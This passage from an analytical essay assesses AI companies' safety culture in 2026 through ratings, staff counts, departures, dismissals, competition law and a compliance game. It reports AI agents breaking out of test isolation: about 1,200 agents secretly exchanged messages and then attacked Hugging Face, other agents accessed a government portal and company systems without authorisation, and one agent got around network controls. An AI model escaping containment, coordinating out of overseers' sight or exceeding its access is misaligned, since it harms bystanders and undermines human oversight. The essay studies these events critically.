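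Both ratings mostly measure what companies have written down. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful. It also found that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring public statements did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to practice, which also applies to much of its own evidence. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

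For example, the institute rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously, with up to 10 points for each. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while none of the other five averaged more than 1. The top three averages are almost equal, but the policies have different strengths. Anthropic received 10 for provisions specific to AI safety and only 3 for how it investigates reports, while OpenAI received 6 for both. OpenAI received 10 for acknowledging a report within seven days and 10 for giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic received 0 for both. An engineer deciding whether to report a concern might care more about those two deadlines than about the average.

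Missing information also counts as zero, so a low score can mean a bad policy or an unpublished one. Google's 5.6 depended heavily on its survey answers, because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so the institute used the company's answers from the previous edition.

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose policy is better than its practice. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that bars a former director from criticising it, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The institute recommended that Meta "align culture with policy".

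Only one of the 37 indicators, on whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear, deals mainly with how staff experience the company. To meet its standard, a company needs an anonymised survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can, no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months, and few leaks. With no published surveys available, the reviewers relied mainly on news reports, court cases and the terms of exit agreements. The institute found no public record of any dispute at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Their staff may be content or afraid to speak, or journalists may pay less attention to these companies. Few leaks could likewise mean that managers deal with complaints or that employees fear getting caught.

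The index's grades also rest on evidence from before the summer's incidents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Counting safety staff

According to a column carried by Mint in March 2026, 373 people worked full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That was about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

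The companies had declined to give the columnist their own figures, so Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It defined such work broadly, including keeping AI tools secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in schemes that pay outsiders to find faults, and fellows on temporary contracts. This breadth could have made the count too high, while employees who reveal little about their work online would have made it too low. Nobody outside the companies can tell which error was larger.

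OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but again declined to give better numbers. xAI did not respond. Anthropic objected to its figure of 119, arguing that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

Anthropic has a point, because an engineer who builds safeguards into a product may do more for safety than a researcher with "safety" in her job title. A company that made safety everyone's job could even be counted as having fewer safety staff than one that put all its safety work in a separate department. But a company where nobody has safety as their main job could make the same argument. If the companies agreed on what counts as safety work, each could publish its own figure and let an outsider check a sample of the jobs.

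Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret. If Glass.ai missed half the safety staff, the true share would be nearly 7 per cent, but there is no agreed standard for whether that is enough. According to the column, about a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the work on protein folding that earned its chief executive a Nobel Prize. What a team of any size can achieve depends on whether it has what it needs and whether managers act on its findings.

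A promise of resources is easier to test. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would dedicate 20 per cent of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately after the two men left. A record of how much computing power the team requested and received would have shown whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. The illustrative draft's test for resources uses this sort of record because a head count would not have revealed the problem.

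### Testimony from former employees

Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). His statement concerned OpenAI when its models were much less capable, and it is useful today mainly because later complaints resemble it. Gizmodo lists several other people in safety roles who left OpenAI, including Miles Brundage, who led its work on readiness for very general AI. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety leaders leave more often than its other managers or than safety leaders at other companies.

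David Robinson's essay of October 2026 is more useful because some of it can be checked. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. The blogger thezvi quotes him as writing that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of helping the financial system to grow without collapsing. The natural reading is that OpenAI employed no such person, and the company could refute that by naming one. That would not entirely answer him, because a company makes poor use of an expert in reactor safety if the expert never meets the person in charge of its safety reports.

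OpenAI reportedly replied that it pauses training when necessary, and that it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments and improving real-time monitoring, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The reported reply did not address hiring. The security and monitoring improvements would be worthwhile, but they don't contradict Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes problems as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as attributing this approach to "unimpeded optimism", a judgement about other people's state of mind that no record could confirm or refute.

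Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, wrote that the core of the criticism, that AI companies have not adopted enough professional safety engineering from other fields, was "substantial and correct". But he thought that practices which had worked a year earlier were inadequate now because the models had become more capable, which is a milder criticism than saying that the culture is broken. Robinson also called the need for such expertise new, and thezvi disagrees with both of them on this point because a company should prepare for dangerous models before it has built them. Achiam's support carries some weight because he had worked with Robinson and described him as sober and not ideological. But both men come from the safety side of the company, and an engineer who launched products there might remember the same years differently.

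Robinson's main target was "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Brundage wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and argued that if models had now become too dangerous to scale up much further, people would have learnt that through it. Brundage answered that people meant very different things by the term. He didn't object to getting some real-world experience, but he did object to companies shipping products with known flaws, which speeds up shipping without speeding up learning.

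Brundage and roon may disagree less than it seems, because roon may be defending a different practice from the one Brundage regrets. The company may have learnt something by releasing a model with a flaw it did not know about, but it learnt much less if the flaw was already on its list of known problems. The illustrative draft's record of open safety objections would let outsiders check whether the company knew, instead of having to choose whom to believe.

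People who leave and speak out may also have their own interests. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but said that he alone decided to speak. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site, reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that some readers wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That request is reasonable, but it should apply equally to employees who defend the company, since their shares may lose value if people believe the critics. A financial interest on either side justifies checking a claim but is not enough to dismiss it.

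### Three dismissals and two accounts

Around the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. If OpenAI punished them for raising concerns, it failed one of the most widely accepted elements of a safety culture, but it may have done nothing wrong if they broke a sensible rule about confidential information.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three safety researchers it fired had described. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This position is close to the idea of a just culture.

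The researchers published their account in a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he wrote that he believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

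Outsiders can't settle this because they do not know what information was involved. Achiam did not think that safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he argued that the type of information was crucial to whether such a severe step was justified. OpenAI prefers to keep employment matters private, which protects the people involved as well as the company. An independent reviewer could read the file in confidence and report whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches unrelated to safety in the same way.

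The dismissals may matter even if OpenAI's account is accurate. The researchers said they feared that the way the company had talked about their departure had discouraged open disagreement. Their colleagues know little more than the public does, so some of them may decide to say less to outside investigators, and the company could lose warnings it wants to hear. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing a clear rule about what staff may tell investigators it invites in.

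### What incident reports reveal about an organisation

Companies have less control over incidents than over policies, although they usually write the first full account. The Hugging Face attack is the best documented of the summer's incidents because OpenAI and METR both reported on it in August. OpenAI dated the attack to 11–13 July but did not discover until 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

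This suggests weak monitoring more than concealment. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, so there was plenty for monitoring to detect. But the figures do not show whether an employee reported a warning sign to a manager and no action followed. That would be much stronger evidence about OpenAI's culture. Readers interested in culture can check any incident report for who approved the test, whether anyone had doubted the precautions beforehand, and how those doubts were handled.

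OpenAI deserves credit for inviting METR to investigate. The first Soviet account of Chernobyl is a reason not to rely only on the organisation that had the accident. But an outside investigator helps only if staff can speak to it freely, which is why Korbak's claim about METR is important. If he is right about why he lost his job, his dismissal undermines METR's investigation, which was the best thing OpenAI did after the attack.

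In another case, which concerns disclosure, Australian officials said that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. Global News reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that OpenAI had taken "way too long to inform the Government". He had his own reasons for sounding firm with a foreign company, but a complaint from the injured party is still useful evidence because the company did not write it.

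Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The dates alone do not show whether Anthropic discovered the earlier breaches late, which would suggest poor monitoring, or knew about them for some time before telling the public, which would suggest a lack of candour. Incident reports should therefore state when the event happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the victim and the public. Readers could then compare how quickly companies discover and disclose incidents.

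### Anthropic and OpenAI compared on two elements

Anthropic and OpenAI are the easiest pair to compare because both have published a lot. The table uses two elements from the illustrative draft: freedom to raise concerns and enough resources for safety work.

| Evidence | Concerns at Anthropic | Concerns at OpenAI | Resources at Anthropic | Resources at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Policy scores 5.7 out of 10, and no recent retaliation case was known by June 2026 | Policy scores 5.4 out of 10, with past disputes over exit agreements | Little | Little |
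| Staff counts | Nothing | Nothing | 119 safety staff, which the company says is too low | No separate figure in the column |
| Testimony | A departing team leader described pressure but not punishment | OpenAI and three dismissed researchers disagree about the reason | Nothing specific | Complaints about computing power in 2024 and missing expertise in 2026 |
| Incidents | Little | The company invited METR in, but one researcher links his dismissal to contact with it | Failed precautions, for which scarce resources are one possible cause | Failed precautions, for which scarce resources are one possible cause |

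The two policies on raising concerns have nearly equal ratings, but the testimony is quite different. The testimony about OpenAI conflicts with the company's written policy, which promises not to retaliate. It also fits older disputes that the Future of Life Institute recorded, including one over exit agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising the company. Yet the dismissed researchers said that OpenAI's culture had encouraged open disagreement and that their dismissal made people less willing to disagree, so they and OpenAI agree about its past culture. The evidence raises a serious question about OpenAI in October 2026, but it does not support the claim that staff there have never been able to object.

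The evidence on Anthropic is thinner than its higher grade suggests. The company publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024, which counts in its favour. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say anyone had punished him for objecting. Tech Brew reported that the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, so resignations on principle do not distinguish the two companies. Thezvi, who talks to staff at several AI companies, finds much more understanding of safety at Anthropic than elsewhere. But he adds that much of the company does not share that culture, and his impressions depend on whom he meets.

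There is too little evidence to rank OpenAI and Anthropic on resources. The column's only separate staff figure is for Anthropic, and the most specific complaint about computing power concerns a team that OpenAI closed in 2024. Both companies had tests whose precautions failed, but this doesn't show that either lacked resources, because a well-funded team can also make a bad mistake. Outsiders would have something to compare if both companies published the record called for in the illustrative draft.

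### Why open companies can look worse

Companies that disclose more produce more bad news about themselves. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents a year, and one reports eight while the other reports one. Someone who counts headlines will think the open company is eight times as dangerous. If the secretive company kept reporting one incident in ten, it would need 80 incidents to get the same number of headlines.

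The AI Safety Index has the opposite bias, since a company that publishes nothing gets no points. DeepSeek has no public record of retaliation, which looks good in the news, and no public whistleblowing policy, for which the institute gave it a zero. Neither fact shows how DeepSeek treats an employee who objects. The absence of bad headlines and the zero both result from the same lack of public information, so an outsider should not treat them as two findings that balance each other.

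Companies that publish their own failures should not be able to blame this bias for all the criticism they receive, because some of the bad news about them comes from other people. Outsiders can ask who revealed an incident first, how long the company had known, and whether it told the people affected before they found out for themselves. Judged on those questions, OpenAI would get credit for inviting METR to investigate, but not for its handling of the Australian portal.

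## Why companies may sign a definition and not act on it

A company can sign a definition of safety culture quickly, but acting on it may mean delaying a product, keeping embarrassing records and falling behind a rival. Even managers who signed in good faith will therefore be tempted to fall short. Several of these temptations became easier to study in 2026, when Anthropic had to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public.

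### New models, shareholders and rivals

AI companies depend heavily on recent releases. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A model that comes out three months late has therefore lost much of the time in which it would have earned the most. Anthropic has also committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

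Fear of a rival can make a company act quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" while Google's Gemini 3 was beating GPT-5 on important benchmarks. According to *AI Roundup 147*, OpenAI held daily calls, moved people between teams to improve ChatGPT and reportedly shelved work on advertising and shopping agents. This shows that a large AI company can drop planned products and reassign staff at short notice, though not that OpenAI neglected safety that month. Such a company would therefore find it hard to argue that it cannot do the same for a safety problem.

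Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models do much of the work of developing their successors. An employee who wanted to halt that work would be asking the company to stop something it says it needs to compete.

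A stock-market listing can discourage a company from delaying a model, because investors and employees who hold shares lose money if the delay lowers the share price. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and that the sale raised $81 billion. But outside shareholders would find it hard to remove Anthropic's leaders for being too careful, because the founders hold a special class of share that, in thezvi's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely.

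A stock market listing can make it riskier for a company to claim falsely that it follows a safety definition, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The company may respond by claiming less. The Hindustan Times article *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive" but gave no figure for its cost.

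### Written findings as evidence

Most of the tests in the illustrative draft depend on written records. Suppose an engineer at Birch writes that a model tried to leave its test environment, and her manager releases the model anyway. If the model damages a hospital's records months later, the hospital's lawyers will ask for the engineer's note because it shows that the company knew about the problem. A cautious company lawyer might advise staff to raise such worries by telephone rather than in writing. Anthropic told investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

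A lawsuit from September 2026 shows how plaintiffs can use a company's own words against it, although the case concerns competition, not an accident. Four American consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and accused them of agreeing to slow improvements to their products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs relied on executives' public statements and press reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that rivals would need a waiver from competition law for some safety conversations, and the plaintiffs now present this as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk.

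A complaint is an unproven accusation that a court may dismiss, but an executive who has seen a colleague's candid remarks used in a lawsuit still has a reason to say less. Companies also have a reason to keep records, because without them they would struggle to show that they had taken care. Drafters could reduce the problem by specifying who may read near-miss reports and requiring names to be removed from shared copies, but a contract between companies cannot stop a court from ordering them to hand over the originals.

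### Competition law

Competition law gives companies a more legitimate reason to hesitate, because cooperating on safety could break it. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

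The dispute became urgent in September, when Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out the essay's three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, with access to staff and the right to publish unfavourable findings. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on common standards and limits to the pace of progress. Democracies would then negotiate with authoritarian governments. The first step is the only one Anthropic promised to take regardless of what others did, and Infobae points out that letting outsiders observe development is not the same as slowing it.

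Limits on pace are the legally difficult part. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that a court could treat them as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover them. Amodei wanted the American government to issue a narrow waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already worked on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not see the need for one. According to the Greek news site Infocom, he gave no details of that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether it involves pace.

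Officials were suspicious of the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. It also describes a useful precedent from 2014, when the American authorities explained that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, unlike sharing prices, output or strategic plans. A report on how an agent escaped from a test is much closer to a cyber threat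 warning than to a launch schedule.

Companies still have some reason to be unsure how far the law lets competitors cooperate. The American authorities withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reviewed the situation after a public consultation ended in May 2026, and at that point the authorities had issued no replacement. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, describes AI companies that wanted to cooperate against people copying their models but were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another.

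European carmakers collaborated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Their case is a warning for anyone drafting a shared definition. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts it along with advice from John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the campaign group Public Knowledge. He thought the AI companies had put themselves in a difficult position by announcing a slowdown, and that they could have stressed common safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

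A definition of safety culture can follow that advice if it sets a minimum that every signatory may exceed and lets each company decide when to stop its own training runs. Signatories can share what went wrong in a test without revealing when they plan to release the model. Competition law may justify having a lawyer at the negotiations, but it does not excuse leaving an engineer's concern unanswered for six months.

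### Whether strict standards protect the companies that write them

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied to Amodei the next day. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them. He compares their plan to the American credit rating system. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved three agencies to rate bonds, but it never published criteria that a newcomer could meet. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

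Gomez has a point about inspectors, but the comparison is weaker as an objection to a definition. Newcomers can follow a published definition without anyone's permission, but they need a company's permission to inspect it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic, reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm with that much to lose may hesitate to publish a damning report.

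Small companies also have practical reasons to worry about a long text. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, told the American competition authorities that unclear rules are harder on small businesses, which may give up lawful activity because they cannot afford a dispute. a16z has a financial interest and was discussing competition law, but its point applies just as well to a safety standard full of vague duties.

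Gomez also has an interest, because Cohere gains when customers distrust the big American laboratories. It sells models that customers can run on their own computers, out of reach of American suppliers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone until the end of the month. Cohere received a "huge number of inbounds" from worried companies and governments, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). Cohere was also the only company in METR's 2025 comparison whose policy set no conditions for halting either development or release, so a firm clause on stopping work would demand more of it than of some of the companies it accuses.

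Supporters of strict standards can reply that rules need not apply equally to every company. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply its full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenues and spending on AI. A shared definition with stricter additions for the most capable models, like INPO's for reactors, would also spare small companies. A company of 12 people can answer a concern in writing within 30 days at least as easily as a company of 5,000.

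The simple version of the accusation, that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals with rules, also fits poorly with its lobbying. *AI #191* (thezvi) reports a leaked draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress, similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company with that aim would be unlikely to ask for weaker rules. But Gomez could answer that an incumbent was still writing the rules, and that it chose ones it could easily follow. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto conference that the solutions should come from the public and government, in consultation with industry. Until governments provide them, drafters can meet part of his objection by giving small companies votes on the text and publishing the criteria for becoming an inspector.

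### How the pressures differ between organisations

Large listed groups such as Alphabet and Meta can more easily afford to release a model late than Anthropic can, because most of their revenue comes from advertising. They also have more reason to fear a scandal that damages their other businesses, which can make them careful or secretive. In September 2026, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal.

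A company that depends on venture capital has to impress investors every year or two. If it publishes a near miss during a funding round, it may lose the money it needs to fix the problem. Its managers will be tempted to put off complying until after the next round, and because another round usually follows, they may keep putting it off.

Many developers of open-weight models see limits on release as an attack on their business model, and they have powerful supporters. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, organised a letter in support of open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it. An open-weight developer might sign a definition of safety culture and then treat everything that happens after download as the user's responsibility.

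Signing may be politically difficult for Chinese companies. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A Chinese executive who signed a text written in San Francisco would have to explain that decision at home. Chinese developers also compete mainly on price, and paying for extra safety staff would reduce that advantage. They might take a definition much more seriously if their own government had helped to draft it.

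Public laboratories, such as the Swiss institutions that released the Apertus model in 2025, have no shareholders to please. They would probably sign readily, then discover that their grants pay for researchers and computing time but not for independent reviewers. Such a laboratory may fail to comply for lack of money, without being tempted to cheat. An assessor who finds no reviewer there should check whether the budget covers one before blaming the director.

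### A game with two companies

A simple game shows when these pressures stop companies from complying with a definition they have signed. Alder and Birch have both signed one. Signing is worth 2 to each company, in goodwill from customers and governments, whether or not it complies. Complying lowers a company's payoff by 1 if its rival also complies, and by 3 if the rival doesn't, because the rival then launches sooner and takes its customers. Each company that doesn't comply also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would harm both companies through lost trust and new laws. The table gives Alder's payoffs for two sizes of this expected harm. Birch's payoffs are the same with the names exchanged.

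| What the companies do | Accident cost of 1.5 | Accident cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Only Birch complies | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Only Alder complies | 2 − 3 − 1.5 = −2.5 | 2 − 3 − 0.8 = −1.8 |
| Neither complies | 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1 | 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4 |

With an accident cost of 1.5, Alder does best by copying Birch. If Birch complies, Alder gets 1 by complying and 0.5 by not complying. If Birch doesn't comply, Alder gets −2.5 by complying and −1 by not complying. Both companies do best when both comply, so neither needs a threat to comply if it has good reason to believe the other will. In this example, Alder should comply if it thinks there is at least a 75 per cent chance that Birch will, and inspection can give it that confidence.

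With a cost of 0.8, trust no longer helps. If Birch complies, Alder gets 1.2 by breaking its word and 1 by keeping it. If Birch doesn't comply, Alder gets 0.4 by breaking its word and −1.8 by keeping it. Both companies therefore ignore the definition and get 0.4 each, although they could have had 1 each if both had complied.

A penalty can change this. If the penalty is above 0.2, complying becomes a company's better choice as long as its rival complies too. To make complying the better choice whatever the rival does, the penalty must exceed 2.2. These figures assume that inspectors catch every breach. If they catch only one in four, the penalties must be four times as large, above 0.8 and 8.8 respectively.

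Alder gains 2 by signing in every row of the table. A company that intends to ignore the definition has as much reason to sign it as one that intends to follow it, so a signature alone is no evidence that a company will comply. Drafters could change that by making membership depend on passing an inspection, because signing would then benefit only companies that comply.

The game ignores everyone outside the two companies, although a bystander such as Hugging Face may bear most of the damage. It is also played only once, while real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so Alder could comply this year and withdraw if Birch cheats. In reality there are more than two companies, and one that complies still suffers from the carelessness of all the others. The game also treats each company as one person, but a manager whose bonus depends on a launch may gain from a breach that harms her employer.

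The most troublesome simplification is that both companies know the accident cost and agree on it. If they disagree, one sceptical company is enough to stop both from complying. Suppose Alder puts the cost at 1.5 and Birch at 0.8. Birch will not comply without a penalty. Alder would comply if Birch did, but it can see that Birch won't, so it will not comply either.

### Decoupling

In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and because having the right departments and procedures brings respect and money. A university, for example, keeps certain departments because universities are expected to have them, even if few students enrol. When such structures get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps them for outsiders to see but carries on its daily work as before, which sociologists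 call decoupling.

People who decouple policy from practice need not be lying. In Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation that does this keeps its goals vague, avoids close inspection and relies on people to assume that others are acting in good faith. An AI company's safety director may sincerely believe in a policy that the engineers have never needed to read.

An outsider can ask when the policy last led the company to delay a launch, refuse a customer or approve a larger budget. If nobody can name an example, the policy may be only for show. Another sign is a safety review that begins after the company has announced the release date. A company that grants every request for an exception has also given up its rule, however carefully it records the exceptions. Outsiders can also compare what executives ask for in public with what their lobbyists ask for in private. The leaked Anthropic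 bill embarrassed the company because it allowed this comparison. Thezvi thought Amodei's later explanation was better than the company's early ones but still found the situation troubling.

A failed precaution is weaker evidence of decoupling than a neglected one. OpenAI tried to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but failed. A company that had decoupled its policy from its work would have skipped the containment, or carried on knowing that the agents could escape.

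### The pledge that Anthropic changed

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A footnote already allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without comparable protection, as long as it said so openly. Version 3.0 of the policy, a February 2026 revision reported by Semafor, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing when it has no significant lead over a competitor.

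Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new version therefore separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added published roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

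This is almost exactly Alder's reasoning when the accident cost is 1.5. Complying alone gives the worst result in the table, so Alder complies only if it expects someone else to comply too. The argument is coherent, but any company can use it, and if all of them do, nobody goes first. It also depends on who is ahead, which the company judges for itself and its competitors will probably dispute.

Anthropic removed the promise and took the criticism, which does not look like decoupling, since a decoupled company would have left the promise on its website and quietly ignored it. Readers can reasonably conclude that Anthropic took its text seriously enough to find it a burden. They can also conclude that a company will drop a voluntary promise once it expects to have to keep it. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic updated the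 policy again in August. If each signatory could revise its own copy of a shared definition that freely, the signatories would soon have different definitions. The drafters should therefore require a company to give several months' notice, with reasons, before it leaves or asks for a change.

### Costly steps in 2026

Other events that year are hard to explain if safety policies are only for show. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent got around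 network controls during training, OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). By late November it had released a successor, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, which mentions models called Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. The short interval does not prove that the earlier decision was for show, since a company is supposed to withhold a faulty model, repair it and try again. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the new model's results on the tests the old one failed.

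On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next big model in January instead of November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to meet a higher standard. It needed time to protect its models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving over 100 more. It had also fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

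A six-week delay is a real sacrifice in this industry because, as Amodei noted, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A company four months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about a third of its lead. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and promised to extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

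The announcement went further than Anthropic's earlier words. Thezvi read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down alone, but a few weeks later it did, at least a little. The game's numbers cannot explain this, because a company in the game never complies alone. Perhaps Anthropic puts the cost of an accident far above 1.5, or expects careful behaviour to attract customers and staff.

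Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a stronger one. Amodei proposed that a law binding every company should begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company can honestly accept a short wait by itself and ask for a longer one that its rivals must also observe. Anthropic's choice therefore gives a rough idea of how much a well-disposed company will do for safety without a common rule.

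Outsiders should be able to find evidence of these steps. In September, Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. If the company repeats the measurement in the same way in the summer of 2027, readers will learn whether the people and machines it moved in November went back to building models once training resumed.

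### Other explanations for the same steps

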